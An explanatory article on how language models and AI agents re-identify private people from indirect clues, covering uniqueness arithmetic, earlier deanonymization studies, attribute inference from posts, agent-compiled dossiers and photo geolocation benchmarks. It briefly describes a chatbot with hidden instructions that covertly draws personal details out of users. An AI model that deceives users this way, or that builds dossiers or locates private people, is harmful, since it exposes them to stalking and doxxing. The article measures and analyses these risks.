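# Re-identification of private individuals by language models from indirect descriptions

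## Why a description without a name can identify someone

Re-identification means linking data without a name to the person the data describe. Computer scientists, who also call it deanonymization, have done this for decades with hospital records, film ratings and phone logs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have extended it to ordinary writing such as forum posts and interview transcripts. Leaving out a name may not protect someone, because a combination of details can fit only one person even when thousands of people share each detail. The people exposed are often private individuals who assumed that omitting their names was enough.

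Suppose someone posts on a forum for a year without ever giving a name. Over that time they mention living in the north-east of the country, working as a veterinary nurse, having grown up in Portugal and singing in a choir. Few people would hesitate to post any of these facts, and each one is true of many other people.

### How four ordinary facts narrow to one person

Say the country has 50 million adults, and take some invented but plausible shares for each fact.

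| Clue | Share of adults | People left | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none yet) | | 50,000,000 | |
| Lives in the north-east | 1 in 20 | 2,500,000 | 4.32 |
| Veterinary nurse | 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 9.97 |
| Grew up in Portugal | 1 in 100 | 25 | 6.64 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 5.64 |

Half a person is an expected number, meaning that if these traits fell at random on the adults of many such countries, there would be on average one full match for every two countries. But the forum user does exist, so the description identifies them if nobody else fits it. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives formulas for the probability of this. If p is the chance that a random person fits the whole description and n is the size of the population, the probability that nobody else fits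 is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Here p is one in 100 million, so the probability is about 61%.

The chance that an attacker using these four clues names the right person is higher, about 79%, because a random guess between two people who fit is still right half the time. A fifth clue that fits one adult in 20 would raise that chance to about 99%.

This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, but often they aren't. Perhaps clinics in the north-east have recruited in Portugal for years, so that one in 20 of the region's veterinary nurses grew up there instead of one in 100. Then the third step leaves 125 people, the fourth leaves 2.5, and the chance of a correct match drops from 79% to about 37%.

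Correlation between traits can also make a person easier to identify. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code (the US postal code) that consisted mainly of a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65. A birth year of 1954 is common in Illinois as a whole, but in that ZIP code it nearly identifies the person. The correct procedure is to multiply at each step by the share of people with the new trait *among those who already fit the earlier clues*. Nobody publishes the share of Portuguese veterinary nurses who sing in a choir, for example, so most real estimates of this kind are rough. Rocher and his co-authors addressed this problem by fitting a statistical model of how attributes occur together.

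Researchers often do the same calculation in bits, as in the last column of the table. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so a trait that a fraction p of people share provides −log₂ p bits. Multiplying the shares is equivalent to adding their bits. The four clues come to about 26.6 bits, one more than the 25.6 needed to pick one adult out of 50 million. That extra bit halves the expected number of matches from one person to half a person, the same result as before. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes just under 33 bits.

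A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) shows how correlation between facts affects the information they provide, measured in bits. A birthday provides 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58, but someone who already knows the birthday gains nothing from the star sign. Someone who knows only that the birthday is in December gains 1.63 bits on learning that the person is a Capricorn.

The figure of 33 bits became a talking point in American privacy politics. After a congresswoman cited it, the technology think tank ITIF replied with *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), which distinguished recognising a person one has seen before from being able to say "Hey, that's Bob!" The distinction still matters because traits can single out one record in a file without revealing a name. To name the person, an attacker needs another source that links the same traits to an identity.

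In practice, identifying someone takes more information than the theoretical minimum because sources are incomplete. The mathematician Terence Tao (2012) put the minimum for singling out one internet user at about 31 bits. He guessed that an intelligence agency with good databases might need 50 or 60, and that a patient person with a public search engine might manage with 100.

### What the older attacks needed

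Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender of 54,805 voters. Many US states were collecting hospital records and sharing versions that omitted names but often kept ZIP code, birth date and gender. Anyone with both datasets could match records on those three fields and link names to diagnoses.

Sweeney used summary tables from the 1990 census to find out how often such a join would point to one person. She estimated that the three fields were likely to make 87% of Americans unique. The share fell to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county. The 87% figure is probably the most quoted in the field, but it may be too high. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

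Neither figure shows whether a particular match is correct. Sweeney's most famous match identified the medical record of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts. Rocher and colleagues later estimated a 58% chance that he was unique on those three fields and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the record had also included his number of children (five), the match would have been 99.8% certain.

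Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that non-demographic data can also identify people. In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Their paper *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) describes a program that scores every record in the file against what an attacker has heard about one subscriber's viewing, giving more weight to films that few people rated. The program accepts the best-scoring record only if its score is well above the second-best, and otherwise reports no match.

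Eight ratings with rough dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. These percentages assume that the attacker already has the ratings. To test one possible source, the two researchers searched the Netflix file for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found two. Both matches were extremely strong, and one exposed a viewing history from which the researchers could guess the person's politics and religious views. They called the test a proof of concept and did not estimate how many IMDb users the method would identify.

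Location data is just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records that located 1.5 million people hourly by their nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them, and making the places and times less precise gave little protection.

Critics replied that uniqueness would collapse in a file covering a whole country, with one estimate as low as 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, modelled the decline and estimated that four location points would still single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove was 22%, so the 93% depends on their model. Correlation between the places a person visits also matters, because the model overstated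 uniqueness when they replaced each person's real cluster of places with places picked at random across the map.

All these attacks used tables in which each row was a person and each column a known kind of fact, and somebody had written code for that particular file. The forum user's choir appears instead in a complaint that rehearsal ran late again. A person has to read and understand the complaint, connect it with a remark from eight months earlier, then find candidates and check them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why two decades of such research left pseudonymous accounts (accounts under a lasting made-up name that is not publicly tied to the owner) largely unaffected. Skilled investigators could do the work by hand, but they reserved it for valuable targets.

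### Protection by effort

This kind of safety is usually called practical obscurity. People have it because finding and joining scattered public facts takes too much work. The phrase appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about criminal records. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) later made the idea more workable for the internet. In their account, online information is obscure if at least one of four barriers hinders people from discovering or understanding it: search engines can't find it, a password or privacy setting guards it, it doesn't identify the person concerned, or an outsider can't understand it. The forum user's posts may be public and easy to search but still obscure because they don't identify their author.

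Obscurity deters less committed searchers because finding someone takes effort, but determined searchers with the right tools can always succeed, according to a 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That protection has weakened because searching now costs less. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to have a language model search the web for the person behind an edited description. In their view, the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but make them cheaper to use.

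The researchers conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users, but that claim is broader than their evidence. To test whether accounts could be traced to real names, they relied mainly on users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and who are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's activity into two profiles and tried to match them. Those profiles probably resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

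### Identifiers, and how to score an attack

A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, an e-mail address or an account handle. An indirect identifier is a detail that many people share and that narrows the field when combined with others, such as a job, a town or a hobby. (Sweeney wrote of explicit identifiers, and used "quasi-identifier" for a combination that is unique or nearly so.)

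Whether a detail identifies someone depends on context. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) produced 822 synthetic interviews, based on real people, to test re-identification. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. Narayanan and Shmatikov refused to draw up a fixed list of identifiers because, they argued, any fact an attacker has about a person can serve as an identifier.

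Precision and recall measure how well an attack works. Precision is the share of the attack's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all identifiable people whom it correctly identifies. If an attack names the people behind 40 of 100 identifiable accounts, abstains on the other 60, and gets 36 names right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 36%. Abstaining more often usually raises precision and lowers recall, so neither number alone is enough to judge an attack.

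Both also depend on the candidate pool, the set of known people or accounts among which the attacker looks for a match. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and almost never with 10,000. The share of targets who are in the pool also matters. Suppose an attack correctly names half of the targets who are in the pool, names nobody for the other half, and wrongly names somebody for 5% of the targets who are not in the pool. If 900 of 1,000 targets are in the pool, it produces 450 correct names and 5 false ones. If only 100 are in the pool, it produces 50 correct names and 45 false ones, so precision falls from 99% to 53% with no change in the method.

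Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It matters because an attacker with thousands of guesses can't check them all by hand. When Wen and Li kept only the names a model marked as high or very high confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest setups with web search. Some models' confidence labels are less useful to an attacker. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those it marked "high" were right only 44% of the time.

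### What an attacker may want to know

Doxxing, the hostile publication of somebody's identity, requires finding out who the person is. An attacker may instead use attribute inference, which means working out an unstated personal fact, such as age or home town, from other things the person has written or shared. This can do harm even without a name, for example when a scammer works out that a forum user is elderly and lives alone.

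An attacker may instead want to find another account belonging to the same person. A stalker who knows a victim's name may look for the victim's pseudonymous account, and someone else may want to link two pseudonymous accounts to build a fuller profile.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Guessing someone's home town correctly does not by itself identify them, and linking two pseudonymous accounts identifies their owner only if one of the accounts leads to a name. But the tasks can help each other, because each inferred fact helps narrow down who the person could be.

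A language model can contribute by several routes, and an attacker can combine them:

- It can infer personal facts from posts and other public traces.
- It can estimate where a photograph comes from, using what is visible in it.
- It can recall a person through memorization, the retention of particular content from its training data, and so answer from parametric knowledge, meaning from its trained weights alone, without search or documents.
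- It can attempt authorship attribution, which is naming the writer of a text from its style and content.
- It can work as an agent, taking several steps and using tools such as web search, to look for a public page that fits the clues.
- It can match accounts across large databases by extracting clues from each account, searching for similar ones, reasoning over the best few and calibrating its confidence in the result.

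## Inferring private facts from posts and public traces

People give away personal facts through details that they don't think of as personal. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a hook turn. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is the city best known for it. The user didn't mention a city or country, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred Melbourne from the comment.

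### From one comment to a town and an age

An invented comment shows how this kind of attribute inference works:

> Missed my tram, so I paid four quid for a bacon breadcake and got the next one. I was in the first year that ever sat GCSEs and I still can't read a timetable.

The price, the word for the roll, the tram and the exams help identify the writer only when combined with background knowledge. A quid is a pound, so the writer probably lives in Britain. People in parts of Yorkshire call a bread roll a breadcake, while people elsewhere in England might say bap, cob or barm. Few British cities have trams, and Yorkshire's only tram network runs through Sheffield and out to Rotherham.

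English pupils take GCSEs at about 16, and schools held the first ones in the summer of 1988. The writer was therefore born between September 1971 and August 1972, and is 54 or 55 at the end of 2026. This is close to certain, unless the writer is joking or took the exams as an adult.

The town is less certain, so it makes sense to give a ranked list. Sheffield has about twice as many people as Rotherham. If its residents are also three times as likely to mention catching a tram, the odds favour Sheffield over Rotherham by about six to one. Nottingham might come third because it also has trams, although people there usually call a bread roll a "cob".

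A language model learns these associations from its training text, so nobody has to program the facts in. It can also write out reasoning much like that in the paragraphs above, although this explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

It is easy to confuse where a writer grew up with where they live now. Someone who grew up in Sheffield and moved to Manchester may still say "breadcake", which is evidence only of where they grew up. If they also mention taking the tram, which is evidence of where they live now, they could be wrongly placed in Sheffield, because both cities have trams.

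Even a correct guess does not identify the person, because perhaps 7,000 people in Sheffield belong to that school year. Picking out one of them takes almost 13 more bits of information.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers were inferring facts about people from their writing long before chatbots existed. Most of their labelled data came from a yearly competition called PAN, which typically supplied tweets labelled with the writer's gender and age. They built specialised programs to predict those few attributes. Staab and colleagues instead gave nine unmodified general-purpose models a person's comments and a fixed set of instructions. On the 2018 PAN data, GPT-4 beat all the earlier approaches by a wide margin.

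In their main test, models had to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The team randomly sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, about 11 per person. The comments came from 381 subreddits (topic forums), which the team chose because personal details were likely to come up there.

To get the correct answers, the researchers read the profiles themselves and wrote down whatever they could infer. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could use a search engine for the hardest labels. They also had the name of each comment's subreddit, which the models did not. The labelling took about 112 hours.

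At best, the model's first guess was correct about 85% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses was correct about 95% of the time (top-3 accuracy). The researchers estimated that the models cost 100 times less than human labellers and were 240 times faster.

The 85% is easy to misread, and a breakdown of the labels helps to explain why.

| Attribute | Labels | Easier (1–2) | Middle (3) | Harder (4–5) |
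| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 311 | 233 | 66 | 12 |
| Location | 251 | 144 | 58 | 49 |
| Relationship status | 168 | 150 | 15 | 3 |
| Age | 149 | 93 | 46 | 10 |
| Education | 123 | 102 | 18 | 3 |
| Occupation | 79 | 72 | 6 | 1 |
| Income | 53 | 37 | 8 | 8 |
| Place of birth | 50 | 41 | 6 | 3 |

Eight attributes for 520 people would be 4,160 labels, but the researchers could fill in only 1,184, or 28%. The models were therefore scored only on facts that a human reader had already worked out, and the result does not mean that a model can discover 85% of what there is to know about a typical Reddit user. Nearly three quarters of the labels were in the two easier levels. About a quarter of all labels were for sex, and random guessing would get roughly half of those right.

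Nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users, so if a labeller and a model both took the same joke seriously, the model's answer counted as correct. But the test also put the models at a disadvantage by hiding the subreddit names, and they still inferred several facts that the human labellers had needed extra information to find.

The models could also have scored highly because they had memorized these profiles during training. The team checked for this and found that the models had memorized only a few very common web addresses and quotations. Inference, unlike memorization, can expose people who don't appear in the training data, because it works on any text that somebody pastes in.

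Staab and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine inferred attributes with public records, such as American voter lists, to find a person's name. This is plausible, but a city and an age are much coarser than the ZIP code and full birth date that Sweeney used to match records. An attacker would usually need several more clues, unless the person lived in a much smaller town.

The team did not publish the Reddit profiles, because they contained real personal information, and released 525 synthetic examples instead. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* with SynthPAI, a collection of about 7,800 comments by simulated users who talk to one another in threads. Each simulated user starts with a written profile, which sets the intended answers before any comments are written. Results for the 18 models they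 tested were broadly similar to those on the real Reddit data. The weakness of such a dataset is that one language model may be unusually good at spotting hints written by another.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later automated profilers have clearly outperformed the simple 2023 method on SynthPAI. Better models can't improve much on a top-3 score of 95%, especially when some of the labels are probably wrong. Progress since then is easier to see in studies that gave models more data or let them search for it.

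### Chatbots, voices and phones

An attacker who runs a chatbot can draw clues out of people instead of waiting for them to post. Staab and colleagues describe a bot with a harmless public purpose, such as helping with travel plans, and hidden instructions to find out about the user. After each reply, the bot updates its guesses and steers the conversation towards the missing details. A question about somebody's commute could lead them to mention a hook turn, which is a clue to where they live. The researchers showed that this was possible with 2023 models, but they tested it on simulated conversations rather than real users.

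A voice recording can reveal private facts about the speaker even when the words do not. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested whether 13 models that accept audio could infer eight attributes of a speaker, including age, health, income and weight. The models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. When they were given transcripts instead, their overall accuracy fell below random guessing, so they must have relied on the sound of the voice. Some models declined to answer certain questions, and GPT-4o-Audio refused every request to guess a speaker's weight.

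A phone holds many kinds of evidence in one place. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called Priva-See to find out what an advertising company could infer from data that people routinely let apps read. The 465 participants ran it on their own phones and decided what it could access. The app asked for contacts, photos, calendar and current location, as well as reminders on iPhones.

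Priva-See took at most 5,000 contacts, 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and only 10 photos. It chose the photos that were most likely to be revealing, starting with screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private" or "secret". It also used the locations stored in photos. The most common one was probably the person's home, and the most distant ones were probably holidays or other important events. (Working out a place from what a picture shows is a separate skill.)

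The app sent this bundle to a secure university server, where Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, searched it for sensitive facts and explained each guess. A second step selected the most revealing results. Even a contact list was informative, because people often use the "organisation" field to record how they know someone, and an entry such as "John Smith, Tinder" can reveal a lot about both people.

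Radway and colleagues report that the system could often make accurate and invasive inferences about participants and the people around them. Seeing these inferences also changed what participants said they would share in future. The researchers think their results understate the risk, since a data broker would have far more computing power and would use more than 10 photos. Their model was also nearly two years old when the paper appeared.

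An app of this kind often already has the user's name or e-mail address, so the main danger is that it can infer much more about them. Consent is also a problem, because a permission screen requests access to the user's photos without explaining what a model could work out from them. John Smith never installed the app, so he was not asked for even this limited consent.

### What an agent's requests reveal

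AI agents also leave a trail when they plan a trip or look up a clinic, because they send requests to outside services, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what the companies handling these requests could infer without seeing the user's conversation with the agent. In one of their examples, the places an agent looks up, along with the requested travel times and means of transport, hint at the user's location, health and religion.

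The PrivacyTrace benchmark contains 1,000 invented people whose characteristics roughly follow population statistics. Each person has 17 attributes and uses an agent for four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. These tasks produced 67,950 requests to real tools. Four language models then had to guess every attribute, even when they had no evidence for it.

Guesses based on a user's requests were right 26.25% of the time on average. Guesses made without seeing any requests, by choosing likely answers, were right 17.97% of the time, so more than two thirds of the apparent success was available to an attacker who knew nothing about the user. Linking the same person's requests across all four tasks raised accuracy to 32.77%.

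Most of the evidence was in the content of the requests and the answers. Adding the content of the requests raised the score by 13.18 percentage points over knowing only which tools the agent had used and in what order. For the answers, the gain was 10.01 points. A company that provides a single tool sees only a small part of this evidence, whereas a platform that passes on all of an agent's requests can see all of it and connect it over time.

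The models correctly guessed a highly specific identifier only 35 times in 16,000 attempts. So the requests leaked some facts about people but rarely revealed who they were. Real users might leak more, because they will give their agents far more than four tasks. They might also leak less, because a language model wrote each benchmark task with access to the person's full profile, and real tasks may reflect people's characteristics less clearly.

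### Dossiers on known people

In all these experiments, researchers gave the model a fixed set of data. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) let an agent collect its own. They gave it the name of a consenting volunteer and enough detail to rule out people with the same name, and the agent wrote a dossier. This tested how much the agent could learn about a named person, not whether it could identify an unknown one.

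The agent used only sources that anyone can query online. According to Antipov's (2026) account of the study for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, these included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search old data leaks. The agent compared scattered facts, formed hypotheses and tested them against other sources with almost no human help. It could also go beyond web search, for example by estimating someone's time zone from the timestamps on code they had published, or by guessing the addresses of web pages that nobody had linked to.

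The researchers compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
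| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

These figures are from Antipov's account. The paper's claim that agents match professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost comes from the first two rows. With the larger budget, the agent still cost about a quarter as much as the professionals and did considerably better. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

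With only seven volunteers, the figure of 18 is imprecise. The conditions also favoured the agent somewhat, because the investigators could not interview anyone, visit places or use some offline sources. But an online-only comparison seems fair for a stalker or scammer working through a long list of targets, who would not investigate in person either.

In the second part of the study, people judged dossiers about themselves. The team produced about 140 dossiers, and 89 volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Readers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact that they thought would have been extremely hard to find, and the median reader counted 11 surprising findings. 27% rated the harm that the information could do as high.

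Readers also estimated how long a person would need to produce something comparable. The median estimate was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the dossier. This is weaker evidence than the test with investigators, since most people have little idea how long an investigation takes, but the ratio is surprisingly close to the one from that test.

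The agent found some things that people had deliberately kept quiet. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, describes a volunteer whose dossier contained a timeline of two overlapping relationships, exposing an affair the volunteer believed was well hidden. Another volunteer was certain that their home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have worked it out. In other cases, the agent connected people to pseudonymous accounts they had used for years, or found that a relative was in a psychiatric institution.

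Relatives and friends had posted some of the information behind these discoveries. This limits what people can do to protect themselves, because deleting their own accounts does not remove what others have posted about them.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information, including an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, a wrong birth year and home town, and slightly altered internship dates. The agent noticed the inconsistencies and described them in its dossier as deliberate light obfuscation. According to 爱范儿, only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking on her used an extra 5% of the budget. This was a single trial, and a person who had planted false information for years might do better.

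The volunteers may not be typical of the people an attacker would choose. The clues included published code, academic acknowledgements and detailed career profiles, which suggests that at least some volunteers worked in technical or academic fields and had left a lot of information online. An agent would probably find less about someone with a common name and no professional profile. The harm ratings could also be too low, because people with a dangerous secret had good reason not to take part. About 50 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have reacted differently from those who did.

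The study still has better evidence of accuracy than the Reddit experiment, because the people who judged the dossiers knew the truth about their own lives.

### When the inference is wrong

Almost 97% of the readers found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false, and the researchers could not determine whether another 2% were true. Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely in a long dossier. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

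In one dossier, the agent mistook a cat for the volunteer's sister after finding a Facebook page that a family had made for the cat. Another dossier wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, and that person said that such an accusation could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements the study assessed could cause significant harm. At these rates, a dossier with 300 statements would contain about nine false ones, including about one that could cause such harm.

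Errors are probably more common when someone screens a large group for a rare trait, just as precision falls when few targets are in the candidate pool. If 1% of a forum's users have an illness, and a model flags 90% of them but also 5% of the healthy users, only about 15% of the people it flags are ill. The accuracy score in the Reddit experiment doesn't measure this problem, because it covers only attributes for which a human labeller had found evidence.

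When 97 out of 100 statements in a dossier are true or at least plausible, the reader has good reason to believe the other three as well. The accurate home address and list of schools make the false accusation more convincing. Mistakes might protect people if half of the dossier were wrong, because an attacker who couldn't tell true statements from false ones would have to doubt them all.

How much a false guess hurts depends on what somebody does with it. An advertiser who wrongly infers a pregnancy may only waste money on pram adverts. If an employer, a suspicious partner or a hostile government believes a false claim about someone's health, sexuality or politics, that person may suffer much as if it were true. They can't dispute the claim if they don't know the dossier exists, and even if they do, they may be able to disprove it only by revealing something else, such as their medical records.

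## Locating people from photographs

Photographs can reveal a location, as the comment about a hook turn did, and they often contain clues that nobody meant to share. Someone who posts a selfie to show off a haircut may not think about the bins and street lamp behind them.

### How a model works out a place

Clues such as plants, terrain and the height of the sun only suggest a part of the world. Script, road markings and the side of the road people drive on can rule out most countries. Roadside hardware can also narrow the location. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), champion players of GeoGuessr, an online game of placing Street View images on a map, wrote down how they reach their answers. In one example, short bollards with a black cap and a vertical reflector point to Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

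*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) presents an attack that uses clues in a photograph to locate it in stages. The model first lists what it can see without guessing a place. It then narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, searching the web and discarding places that conflict with the evidence.

One photo looked down on a shopping street with two readable shop signs and a third, fainter one in the distance. The buildings and road markings suggested an American suburb, and the mix of shops suggested Texas. The model then found a development in Austin that contained all three shops. It also named an apartment building as the viewpoint, which could well be the photographer's home.

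The reasons models give for their guesses are less reliable than the guesses themselves. Talreja and colleagues found that models often name a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that aren't in the picture. So someone who hides the clue a model mentions may leave the one it relied on visible.

Researchers automated this task long before chatbots could do it. According to James Hays's Georgia Tech lecture, he and Alexei Efros published im2GPS in 2008, which searched 6 million Flickr photos of known location for the closest matches to a given photo. Other systems divided the map into cells and learned to pick the right one. According to *GeoShield* (2025), matching needs an enormous reference collection, and fixed cells limit how precise an answer can be. PIGEON, a 2023 system from Stanford, picked a cell and then refined its guess within it. Its developers reported that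 it beat top GeoGuessr players. General-purpose models, which anyone can use, now roughly match these specialised systems without extra training.

### Tests on ordinary photos

Researchers usually report the share of guesses that land within 1 km (street level), 25 km (city level) and 200 km (region level) of the true location. They also report the median error. The mean is less informative because a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate it. In Shi and colleagues' test of Gemini-3-Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, the median error was 9 km and the mean was 521 km.

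Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos around California with iPhones, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They compared 13 models with 268 amateurs, who could search the web. The median location error was 4.4 km for GPT-5, 4.6 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 km for the amateurs.

These medians leave out photos for which a model gave no usable address, which made up 15% of the photos for Gemini and 22% for GPT-5. GPT-4o had a median error of only 0.4 km, but it answered for just 13% of the photos. A fairer measure is the share of all photos placed within 564 metres, the distance at which California's privacy law treats a location as precise. That share was 19.7% for Gemini and 6.0% for the amateurs.

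Three tests from 2026 used newer models and more varied places. Shi and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photos from six world regions and excluded famous landmarks. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave its models 6,000 Flickr photos and no search tool. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026), Postma and Ramalho used 52 photos that had never appeared online. They work for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that often has to work out where a picture was taken.

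| Test | Model | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash, with search | 9.2 km | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, no search | 37.0 km | 23.7% | not reported |
| Postma and Ramalho | Several, including Claude and Gemini models | not reported | at least 19% | over 50% for the best |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each test used different photos. But the tests show fairly consistently that a good model can place about a fifth to a quarter of ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Shi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents per photo.

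Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that Gemini 3 Pro found the "exact position" of 66% of private, mostly European photos. However, naming the right city could count as exact. They describe a set of 100 photos, but nearly all their percentages match fractions with a denominator of 41, so the scores may be based on far fewer photos.

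### Models against experts

Language models' ability to work out where a photo was taken drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a model that could zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasoned. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about its guesses, and his post spread on Hacker News. The photography site PetaPixel tested the model in *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). It identified the exact vantage point of a view over a Japanese lake, but gave the wrong district for another photo "with misplaced confidence". In a match that Willison describes, o3 narrowly beat a strong GeoGuessr player on total score, though it won only two of the five rounds.

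Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, was calmer, comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. He said that people still had to check the result. A test by his group that June supported his view. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that the group tested 20 models on 25 travel photos, and that only a few ChatGPT models did better than Google Lens, an existing image search tool, and only slightly.

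GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that when Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models and 20 of the photos, GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high. Only Google's AI Mode identified the town in a photo of a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many older models placed it in a different Dutch resort that also has a Ferris wheel, and two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France.

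By October 2026, Postma and Ramalho had found marked improvement, with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performing best. Under some conditions, these models narrowed down a location faster than a person could. None came close to finding the exact spot every time.

Anthropic calls its best models nearly superhuman at locating outdoor photos. It cites Mythos Preview's median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for players in GeoGuessr's top division. But the players' figure comes from a different study, in which they could look around Street View scenes. The players therefore had more information per scene than the model did, but the two sets of places may not be equally hard to locate.

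Talreja and colleagues compared people and models on the same kind of Street View scenes. The reigning GeoGuessr world champion named the right country 97% of the time, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested. Newer models are now well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the champion may no longer lead. The comparison with amateurs matters more for privacy, because few stalkers have a champion's skill.

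### Familiar places and web search

A model might recognise a photo from its training data instead of working out where it was taken. Of Shi and colleagues' 525 photos, 479 came from existing datasets, and Anthropic's photos came from a well-known Flickr collection. To check for this, Anthropic also tested photos from after its models' training data ended and got a similar spread of results. Bellingcat's unpublished photos also produced similar success rates, so memorisation probably explains little of the models' performance.

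A model can know a place well because thousands of other people have photographed it. An attacker can benefit from this, but accuracy varies by place. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in under-represented regions. They also did better with landmarks and street-level city scenes. Luo and colleagues' California results may overstate the risk elsewhere, because California was one of the models' strong areas.

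Web search seems to improve precise guesses more than approximate ones. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini for a location, adding search raised the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location from 7.6% to 11.1%, but the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. This makes sense if search mainly helps a model look up a shop or street name it can already read in the photo.

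Luo and colleagues saw a larger gain when they gave o3 its tools on 50 Street View images. The median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. But the tools included zooming as well as search, and Street View images are already online.

### From a place to a person

Locating a photograph to within 1 km still leaves about 16,000 residents in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, since a circle of that radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres. Picking out one of them takes another 14 bits of information. A circle with a 25 km radius can hold more than a million people, so knowing someone's city is rarely enough to identify them.

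Photographs that reveal a home address are especially dangerous because voter lists and property records can link the address to a name. In Luo and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 32 photos in the correct census block, the smallest area in the American census and often home to only a few dozen people. An attacker who knows what the person looks like could then watch the street for them.

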